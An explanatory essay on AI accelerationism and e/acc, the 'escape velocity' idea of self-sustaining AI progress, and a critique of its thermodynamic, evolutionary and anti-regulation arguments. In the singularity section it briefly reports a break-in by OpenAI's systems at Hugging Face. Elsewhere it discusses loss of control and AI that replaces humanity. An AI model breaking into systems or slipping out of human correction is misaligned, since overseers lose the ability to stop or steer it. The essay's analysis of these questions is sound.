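# The accelerationist case on AI progress and the claim that it is approaching escape velocity

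## Who are the AI accelerationists, and what does "escape velocity" mean?

AI accelerationism is the view that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it down. Its supporters count delay as a loss because they expect very large benefits, including cures, wealth and, for some, the spread of intelligence beyond Earth. Some also claim that AI systems now help so much with AI research that progress will soon be able to sustain itself, a point sometimes called "escape velocity".

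People can believe that AI progress is about to run away without wanting it to, and the reverse is also possible. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, wrote that AI research will be automated from end to end in our time, and called this a "reluctant view" because he doubts that society is ready. Clark co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which in June 2026 asked for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist with a long record of optimism about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI is still too weak to keep itself going.

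### From Nick Land to e/acc

The word "accelerationism" is older than the argument about AI. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market instead of out of it, and took from Nietzsche the phrase "accelerate the process". Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, took up the idea without the caution they had advised. The critic Benjamin Noys gave the tendency its name in 2010, intending it as a pejorative.

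Land's core idea is that capitalism runs on positive feedback, which amplifies change. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to hold a room at one temperature. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes commerce and industry as stimulating each other without limit, for no purpose beyond more growth. He calls mankind capitalism's "temporary host, not its master."

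Others on the left wanted the speed without the capitalism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism in 2013, and an essay of the same school in the art journal e-flux complained that the market had delivered little more than "marginally improved consumer gadgetry", so that politics would have to direct technology toward something better. Land thought this hopeless, since on his account capital simply is whatever accelerates. (Some white supremacists also use "accelerationism", for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society, a usage that has nothing to do with speeding up AI.)

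Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came out of Twitter. Nadia Asparouhova recounts in her 2024 essay for The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*, that early in the Covid pandemic a handful of pseudonymous users began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat feature. Many of them worked at large technology companies and disliked it. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the earliest known posts about e/acc to May 31 and June 1, 2022. In one of them a user claims to have "invented a new philosophy with the boys". The user "Beff Jezos" made a grander announcement and later admitted that it was partly a joke.

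Within weeks, on July 10, 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its list of points runs from thermodynamics through evolution to free markets. In a footnote, they acknowledge that Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence.

The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has focused much of its effort on the dangers of AI. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation from March of that year, Jezos said the group had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on people who he thought wanted to control everyone's lives.

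That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Asparouhova thinks e/acc spread well beyond AI circles because it appealed to engineers who had faced years of public anger at their industry and now saw its leaders asking for restraint. Jezos offered them "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

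In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he cites Land and looks forward to a human population of 50 billion and the settling of other planets. Two months later Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

### What different accelerationists want

Three quite different hopes go under the one label, and evidence that would sink one of them can leave the others afloat.

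Some accelerationists welcome AI as a successor to humanity. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and say that parts of the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists. In this view, intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, and loyalty to the human form will one day look as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The notes do not call for human extinction, but they do not require human survival either. This view rests on a claim that physics favours the growth of intelligence.

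The roots of this strand predate Twitter. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* ties e/acc to the extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists who discussed nanotechnology, space and mind uploading on mailing lists. Land is closest to this group, although "welcome" is too warm a word for him.

Other accelerationists want human prosperity sooner and don't base their case on physics. In late 2023, Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, defended e/acc as an effort to create "as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces his post with some scorn. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026), the essayist James Pethokoukis addresses his readers as fellow friends of growth, progress and abundance, and he takes the bottlenecks in AI self-improvement as seriously as the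 evidence for it.

The "progress studies" movement is close to accelerationism. It grew from a 2019 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a science of how living standards rise. They were writing about progress in general, and concluding that the next AI model should be trained sooner requires a further argument.

The rest are people who mainly oppose regulation. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the removal of "unnecessary red tape and over-regulation", and the games entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name. This position doesn't require an opinion about superintelligence. It has practical precedents. Asparouhova recalls that the United States once treated cryptographic code as a munition under export control, and that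 technologists fought for the right to share it. The e/acc notes make a more theoretical argument that regulators steer a chaotic economy with models far too simple for the job and suppress the variety that lets it adapt.

Individual accelerationists can hold more than one of these positions. Verdon is a post-humanist who also distrusts regulators, and Andreessen wants abundance and thinks that rules stand in its way. The distinctions still matter because an objection to one position may not apply to another. Proof that advanced AI would displace humanity would defeat the argument from human prosperity, but a consistent post-humanist could accept that outcome. Similarly, an error in the thermodynamics would weaken Verdon's case without affecting Pethokoukis's.

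Verdon and bayeslord coined the label "e/acc" with their friends, Andreessen and Tan put it in their social-media profiles, and the Turing Church essayist looked for reasons to refuse it and found none. Most writers on progress and abundance get the label only from others, if at all. Asparouhova places Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, the best-known journalists writing about "abundance", in the same shift in mood as e/acc, but she notes that not all of this activity belongs to the movement.

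The older accelerationists are divided about e/acc. Land has expressed support for it, while Xenogothic, writing as one of the "original" accelerationists, dismisses it as "a centrist accelerationism". Tan describes it in similar terms, calling himself a moderate Democrat and the movement nonpartisan. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right.

Accelerationists can support work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Bayeslord called such work "reliability engineering" and said he valued it, but he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." The dispute is over how large the danger is and who should manage it. E/acc's supporters mostly think the risk of extinction is negligible, and they trust competition among many AI systems to handle it better than a government would. Vitalik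 Buterin's related proposal, d/acc, would speed up defensive technologies ahead of the rest.

### Escape velocity, in physics and on loan

In physics, escape velocity is the lowest speed at which an unpowered object will never fall back. For a body of mass M and a starting distance r from its centre, the speed is √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. At the Earth's surface it is about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance. A stone thrown upward at 11 kilometres per second would climb a very long way but eventually fall back.

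Two features make the idea attractive to borrow. There is a sharp threshold, and beyond it the object needs no further push.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil applies the term "escape velocity" to ageing. Each year a person lives uses up a year of remaining life, and medical progress gives some of it back. If medicine gives back four months a year, people still lose eight. "Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which it gives back more than twelve. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that we will reach it, but when the host suggested that he had imagined people living forever, he said that was not exactly his claim. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he puts the date at around 2032.

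In economics, "escape velocity" became popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when central bankers and commentators used it for the pace at which a recovering economy can keep growing without government stimulus. They meant an escape from stagnation to ordinary growth. Writers on AI sometimes mean something much larger. Pethokoukis uses "the Singularity" for a period of growth so rapid that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble."

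The phrase "escape velocity" has no settled meaning when applied to AI. An early use is the title of *AI escape velocity*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Bessemer in which Talia Goldberg talks with Kurzweil. The title was in use by September 2024, when Bessemer (2024) listed the interview in a book on AI. The interview's introduction mentions the rush of new models that spring but doesn't define the phrase. Since the conversation also covers longevity escape velocity, the title may just be a play on Kurzweil's own term. The accelerationist essay in e-flux also has "escape velocities" in its title, but there the phrase refers to escaping neoliberal capitalism.

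Researchers who have tried to define the AI threshold precisely use terms other than "escape velocity". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it a "software-driven intelligence explosion", a loop strong enough to speed up AI progress even if the supply of computing power and human researchers stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it "self-sustaining acceleration", with almost the same condition, that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows a term from nuclear physics, calling a system critical when a small gain in its ability to do AI research raises later research productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain.

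These definitions agree in substance that "escape velocity" is the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to sustain itself. The rocket metaphor is misleading, though, because an object that has passed escape velocity keeps slowing down forever, even though it never stops. Accelerationists picture progress that feeds on itself and gets faster, which is more like a chain reaction, and Land used the hydrogen bomb as his comparison.

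The rocket comparison also misleads by suggesting a single speed that could be measured. The threshold depends on the balance between how much each new model raises research productivity and how much harder the next improvement is. If each model made research 20 percent more productive but the next equal improvement took 30 percent more work, progress would slow, even if the models looked impressive and no humans worked in the lab. (These figures are invented, and the real calculation is harder.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns against treating the full automation of AI research as enough for self-sustaining acceleration, as some writers have.

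### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The idea that machines might improve machines in a runaway process dates from 1965, when Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

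The weak point in the argument is "unquestionably", because a machine could be able to design a better one without the improvement being large or the next step being quick. Each step might yield half the gain of the one before, and then the series would level off. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later enthusiasts sometimes drop.

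The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its other famous name, the singularity. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to build superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he chose the name because the old models of human affairs would no longer apply beyond that point. The newsletter Telling the Future traces the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that ever-faster technical change was carrying humanity toward "some essential singularity". Vinge did not see this as clearly good, and wrote of the end of the human era and possibly the physical extinction of the human race.

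Escape velocity is a threshold, the intelligence explosion is what might follow if AI passes it by a wide margin, and the singularity is the effect this would have on human history. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, makes a similar distinction between growth and its historical effect. It says a singularity claim has to specify a quantity and assert both that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will produce a break in history. Someone could accept the accelerating growth and still deny the break.

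In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to describe the singularity as already under way. Elon Musk said that it had arrived, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same a few weeks later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in its "foothills". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also reports the view of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, that such talk is "made up". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought that a recent break-in by OpenAI's systems at the software company Hugging Face did not prove that the singularity had arrived. It is hard to say who is right because the word is used in different ways. The Week takes it to mean the point where people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, Pethokoukis means economic growth, and Vinge meant the end of the human era.

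### Self-improvement and how people measure it

"Recursive self-improvement" is the most common name for the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes a closed version of this loop, in which each version of a model produces the next and human engineers no longer need to build any.

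Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the phrase "recursive self-improvement" applies. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way by Forethought's definition but still to come by Favaro and Clark's. Narrow examples go back years. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, improved by playing itself millions of times until it beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. Scientific American recounts this example and adds that the runaway systems Good described do not exist yet.

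Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement could do enormous good in science and health care, but might also raise the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems or the course of their development. Alignment would matter more under such self-improvement than it does today, because a flaw in one model could pass into the successor it builds.

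The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is one of two measures that often come up in arguments about the speed of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need, though the model may finish in minutes. Anthropic's models had a time horizon of a little under an hour in early 2025, and by mid-2026 the company's latest models could complete tasks that take a person more than a working day.

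The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Models can then be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

Both numbers measure how capable models have become. They don't measure escape velocity, because capabilities can rise quickly when companies buy more chips and hire more people, even if the AI itself contributes little. Locating the threshold requires knowing how much a given improvement in a model speeds up the research that produces the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that existing evaluations measure parts of this loop but do not yet identify that effect.

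## Do the laws of physics favour faster AI progress?

Verdon and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, rest much of their case for speed on thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy. They put together *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* quickly and in point form, so the argument needs some tidying. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, mostly by giving off waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
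2. Life came out of this process. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence does the same thing on a shorter timescale, because an intelligent creature can spot patterns that lead it to resources.
4. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that consist of many people. Capitalism sends resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
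5. Varied, competing firms adapt better than a system under central control. Verdon and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher for this.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and hasten the arrival of larger and smarter civilisations.

### What Jeremy England showed

England developed these ideas at MIT. Scientific American quoted him as saying that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill." His papers are more careful and start from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999.

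Imagine filming a crowd of jostling particles in a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature never changes. The laws of motion allow the film to run in either direction. Crooks's relation gives the odds:

probability of a path ÷ probability of the same path reversed = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat the particles release into the bath, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The relation holds even when an outside force drives the particles, as long as the force also runs backwards in the reversed film.

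England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used similar reasoning to calculate the minimum heat a self-replicator must give off. The reverse of replication is a new copy falling apart into its ingredients. The less likely that is, the more heat the copying must release, so anything that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time has a high minimum. England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, gives off less than three times its minimum. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour, the minimum is about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, which raises its minimum to 16, so it could not copy itself that fast using the same reaction.

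This result sets a minimum for the heat that replication must release. It doesn't show that matter tends to release more than the minimum, and England found the bacterium remarkably efficient.

Even the minimum heat that copying must release is in dispute. Physicists usually read England's bound as linking the heat per copy to the rate at which each replicator makes copies and the rate at which each one reverts to its ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no real replicator can have both rates fixed. If the bound is extended from one replicator to a population, the minimum heat per copy grows without limit as the population grows, which is impossible. Real replicators can instead break down into waste products, in which case copying and decay are separate processes and no universal law connects them. Kolchinsky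 accepts the general theory and objects only to this use of it.

Dissipative adaptation is a bolder idea because it concerns which structures form in the first place. Verdon and bayeslord take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. But the exponential in Crooks's relation compares a path with the same path run backwards, not two different futures. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls England's own theory "still somewhat controversial" and makes the same objection to it, that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reverse but may still be less likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

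Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) tried to compare different futures in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. In their formula, an outcome is more likely if it covers more microscopic arrangements, if fewer high energy barriers stand in the way, if the system gives off more heat on average in reaching it, and if that heat varies little between runs. Other things being equal, more dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely. The intuition comes from resonance. A spring absorbs much more energy from a push that matches its natural rhythm, and some arrangements of matter are similarly better matched to the energy source that drives them.

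Other things are usually not equal. Perunov and colleagues describe how these effects compete and warn that the path with the highest average dissipation need not be a likely one. In their example, a particle sits in the middle of three energy wells. When they shake the left-hand well and its barrier, the particle is more likely to hop left than right, and it gives off heat when it does. To get such a clean result, they had to choose the shaking so that the chance of hopping back was the same from either side.

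More dissipation can also make living systems work worse. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, give three examples from models of biological processes. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and uses the molecule ATP as fuel, is most efficient at about 3.5 millimoles of ATP per litre. Adding more ATP increases dissipation but lowers efficiency. A chemical clock is most regular at an intermediate level of dissipation, and a model of how cells adapt to a stimulus also does not improve steadily as dissipation increases. According to *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), natural selection should favour high-performance molecular machines, for which avoiding dissipation can matter as much as using it well.

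In *Entropy and Frenesy*, Maes (2026) argues that kinetics does much to determine which structure forms. Kinetics here means how long a system stays in each state and how easily it passes to the next. He compares the process to playing a flute, where the player's breath supplies the energy but the shape of the pipe and the open holes determine the note.

Physics therefore supports a weaker claim than the first step of the e/acc argument, namely that a steady flow of energy makes complex structures possible and, in some systems, favours the ones that absorb energy well. Some sympathisers also have doubts about the first step. The essayist at Turing Church, who agrees that people should align with the will of the universe, thinks that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics.

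### From bacteria to companies

In principle, someone could apply England's formulas to a company, because the formulas only require an observer who can sort the microscopic arrangements of matter under some label. In England's thought experiment, a microbiologist looks at every possible arrangement and counts the healthy bacteria. An accountant could count solvent companies in the same way.

But the formulas then require the probability of the reverse process, in which the company turns back by chance into the money, materials and unemployed engineers it started from. England could estimate the probability of reversal for a bacterium from how long its chemical bonds last. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017) finds the same requirement for particles that assemble themselves into larger structures. Perunov and colleagues admit that anyone who knew all the reversal probabilities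 might as well simulate the full system. Nobody has such probabilities for an economy, so the steps from life to intelligence and from intelligence to capitalism are analogies.

The analogies have some basis, since richer societies have generally used more energy and market prices combine information that no single buyer or seller has. But dissipation is a poor measure of intelligence or civilisation. A forest fire turns free energy into heat much faster than the forest did. A defender could fairly answer that the forest would have gone on capturing sunlight for centuries, and that a wise civilisation could do so for billions of years. That answer, though, makes the long-run total what counts, and a civilisation that grew quickly and then destroyed itself would do badly by that measure.

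### Fisher's theorem and the market

Verdon and bayeslord state Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" as the claim that the average fitness of any collection of organisms changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society should keep its variety high. Fisher's theorem is narrower. It holds that the rate of increase in average fitness *due to natural selection* equals the *additive genetic* variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) calls this increase a "partial increase" because it counts only the change selection causes by altering how common each gene variant is.

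Suppose that half of a population leaves 1.2 offspring each and the other half 0.8, and that offspring take after their parents exactly. Mean fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.04. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 60% of the population, so mean fitness rises to 1.04, an increase exactly equal to the variance.

A variance can't be negative, so selection by itself can only push mean fitness up, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* points out. That understandably appeals to people who admire competition. But fitness also depends on other things, which Fisher grouped together as the "deterioration" of the environment. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes this deterioration as at least as important as selection for the total change in fitness. Rival species also improve. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes Fisher's expectation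 that the gains and losses would roughly cancel, keeping the general level of adaptation nearly constant.

Average fitness can even fall. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of a population in which each individual does better by being selfish. Selection favours selfish individuals, which on its own raises average fitness. But as selfishness spreads, everyone has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness ends up lower than before.

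The mathematics also applies to firms, up to a point. *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations* (2015) derives a general form in which genes are only one case, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) aims to unify natural selection, learning and economics under one method. If "fitness" means growth in market share, competition shifts business toward the faster-growing firms. The effect lasts to the extent that whatever made them grow persists or other firms can copy it, so growth that came from luck has no lasting effect.

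But fitness in this sense is whatever makes a firm grow, which might be making a better product or locking customers in. As in the selfishness example, a company that fills search results with machine-written junk may gain customers while making search worse for everyone, including itself.

The theorem also leaves out invention. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives its conditions as no mutations and an infinitely large population, with selection choosing among options that already exist. In an economy, new ideas play the role of mutations, and accelerationists care about them most. The population condition isn't met either, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies.

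Policies fit worse still. A law doesn't leave offspring, and governments copy each other's laws for many reasons besides success.

Biologists disagree about how much the theorem explains. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, the consensus among mathematical population geneticists is that it is true but that nobody has yet shown its biological significance. Verdon and bayeslord could drop the theorem without weakening their argument much. It is common sense that competition needs a variety of options to choose from, and selection does tend to reduce variety (in the example above, the variance drops to 0.0384 after one generation). But regulation can also increase variety, as breaking up a monopoly would.

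### Does it follow that people should help?

Even if the universe favoured larger and smarter civilisations, it wouldn't follow that this is good or that anyone should help it along. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

One critic, whose essay the Foundation for American Innovation republished, accepts most of the e/acc picture but disagrees on this point. The critic imagines AIs that rearrange all the atoms in the solar system into one intricate crystal, an extraordinarily improbable state of matter that would be worth nothing to anybody. Free energy allows useful work, but someone has to decide what is useful. A reader commenting under the original notes made the point more bluntly, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

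Physicists who knew entropy well have drawn different morals from it. Maes recounts that by 1885 Rudolf Clausius, who coined the word, was urging future generations to practise "a wise economy" with nature's energy and not squander what they could never replace. England has also distanced himself from grand readings of his work. After a Dan Brown novel used a fictional version of him to help argue that God is irrelevant, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the language of physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life". A mailing-list thread, *Proofs of God?* (2017), reproduces the article.

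The best e/acc reply is to argue openly from the value that life and intelligence are good and ought to last, and to add that a civilisation that tries to stand still will eventually fail. Verdon and bayeslord come close to this when they call life a "very special state of matter" that people should seek to maintain. The argument is respectable, but it limits the role of physics to helping work out which course gives intelligence the best chance of lasting. Someone could share the value completely and still conclude that the best course is to go slowly.

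Thermodynamics is also of little use for predicting how fast a change will happen. Under everyday conditions diamond is less stable than graphite, but it doesn't noticeably turn into graphite because the change has to get over a very high energy barrier. Accelerationism is a view about how fast to go, and a law of nature could similarly guarantee superintelligence without determining whether it takes ten years or ten thousand.

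An accelerationist can reasonably answer that, although classical thermodynamics works with infinitely slow changes, newer physics does include time. Maes notes in *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) that even a heat engine must dissipate energy to do work in a finite time, and England's bound (if it survives Kolchinsky's criticism) ties faster replication to more heat. Speed and dissipation are therefore connected, but this means that going faster dissipates more energy, not that physics favours going faster. A car, for example, burns more fuel per kilometre at 150 kilometres an hour than at 90.

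If superintelligence is inevitable, it is unclear why it would need a movement on Twitter to promote it. Verdon and bayeslord can reply that they describe a bias and not a certainty. A particular civilisation can stagnate or die out, and the bias takes effect through the people who build things. I think most readers would find that coherent, but it gives up inevitability, and people who build slowly or insist on safeguards are then as much a part of the universe as anyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation essay takes a similar view, comparing AI to a phase transition, like water freezing. Physics may pull civilisation into some new state, but several states are possible, and some are much better for humans.

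### The case against central control

Verdon and bayeslord also argue that central control of a complex society fails, and this argument could be right even if everything they wrote about entropy were wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related case against central planning in the 1940s without using thermodynamics.

They also argue that regulators see only part of what is going on, because information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everybody, they say, would have to reason with models simple enough for humans to follow, and society is more complex than that. They also consider hierarchies fragile, because corruption at the top affects everything below it.

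A good deal of this is plausible. An agency trying to decide in 2022 which uses of language models would prove valuable would probably have guessed badly. But the argument goes too far in treating regulation in general as an attempt at what they call "top-down optimal control". People can control some features of a system without predicting it in detail. A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature even though the air moves chaotically, and governments took lead out of petrol without a model of the whole economy.

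The complexity argument is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to choose the best AI designs or plan the industry's growth, but a less serious one for a regulator who requires a safety test before release or makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Simple rules can also have unforeseen drawbacks, which is a reason to keep them few and easy to revise.

If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of a regulation, nobody can predict the effects of an unregulated race to build superintelligence either. Verdon and bayeslord answer that an adaptive system will beat a static one in the long run, and they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Trial and error has a good record where people can survive the errors. Thousands of restaurants can close, for example, without endangering the restaurant trade. But if a single failure could ruin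 everyone, trying more approaches would create more chances of that failure. No general theory of complexity can settle whether AI carries this risk, because the answer depends on the details of AI itself.

The argument also applies to companies. A large AI laboratory is a hierarchy with a few people at the top, and a handful of these laboratories make decisions that affect everyone else. In a side note, Verdon and bayeslord praise "network states", small jurisdictions with different rules that compete for members and capital. The same reasoning would support letting many governments try different AI laws, or none, and seeing which approaches work.

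### Would unconscious minds lose out?

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. Accelerationists who welcome AI as humanity's successor have good reason to worry about zombies. If the machines that spread to the stars felt nothing, their success would be worth little on many views of what matters, however intelligent they were. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry, saying that unconscious intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious ones.

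They offer no evidence for this, and in the philosophers' sense of "zombie" it can't be right. A zombie does everything its conscious twin does, so it captures the same energy and makes the same number of copies, and selection can't favour either one.

The claim makes more sense if it means that consciousness brings a practical ability that no unconscious system can match. Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful to them, or at least came with something useful at little extra burden. But evolution was working with nerve cells, and engineers have often reached the same result by other means, as with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. If consciousness uses extra energy without improving performance, conscious machines would be at a disadvantage.

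Verdon and bayeslord also suggest that consciousness arises by itself once an intelligence is large and complex enough. If so, there would be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious minds to outcompete, and the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary. They offer this as an assumption, and neither England's physics nor Fisher's theorem bears on it.

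## How do accelerationists weigh the cost of delay against the risk of extinction?

Accelerationists who care mainly about human welfare have a simpler argument than the one from physics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. The obvious objection is that advanced AI might kill everyone.

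How the harm of delay compares with the risk of extinction depends on whose lives count. On a "person-affecting" view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On an "impersonal" view, it also matters whether future people get to exist, and there could be an enormous number of them.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom also wrote the best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) at first sounds accelerationist. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling there. If simulated people also count, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

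Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and so does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore considers a one-point cut in the risk worth more than ten million years of delay, and sums up the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!" His title used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands at all, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page from the Effective Altruism Forum.

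People who cite Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" against accelerationists often leave out its last section, which considers the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction is terrible because it cuts short the lives of existing people, by about 40 years each on average. Some people now alive might also get to enjoy a vastly better future, but only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom concludes that someone with this view should emphasise speed, and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

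### Would AI end intelligent life or replace it?

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning works for asteroids but not for AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, intelligent life might never arise on Earth again. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still be running, and could go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this prospect an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, whereas e/acc's post-humanists might welcome it. But he thinks the stakes are those eight billion lives, not the 10²³ people who might come later, so the possible deaths of people alive today have to be weighed against the deaths that AI could prevent and the wealth it could create.

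Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years. He points out that the abilities that would make AI dangerous would also make it useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has described AI systems that master molecular nanotechnology, and Barnett says that technology this powerful could just as easily cure ageing. A reader replied that "just as easily" is far too strong, because curing ageing is a narrow target, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale.

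The replacement argument also doesn't cover every way AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, gives the example of people using AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can keep running without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would shut down too.

If AI does survive human extinction, the argument depends on its civilisation being worth about as much as ours. One objection is that the machines might not be conscious. Barnett replies that this assumes, without justification, that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. But even conscious machines might have strange or miserable lives. Dylan Richardson, another reader, suggests that their experience might come in brief bursts that start and stop with each task, or consist of agony that only human approval relieves. Nobody has good evidence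 either way, so it is risky to count on AI minds to make up for the loss of humanity.

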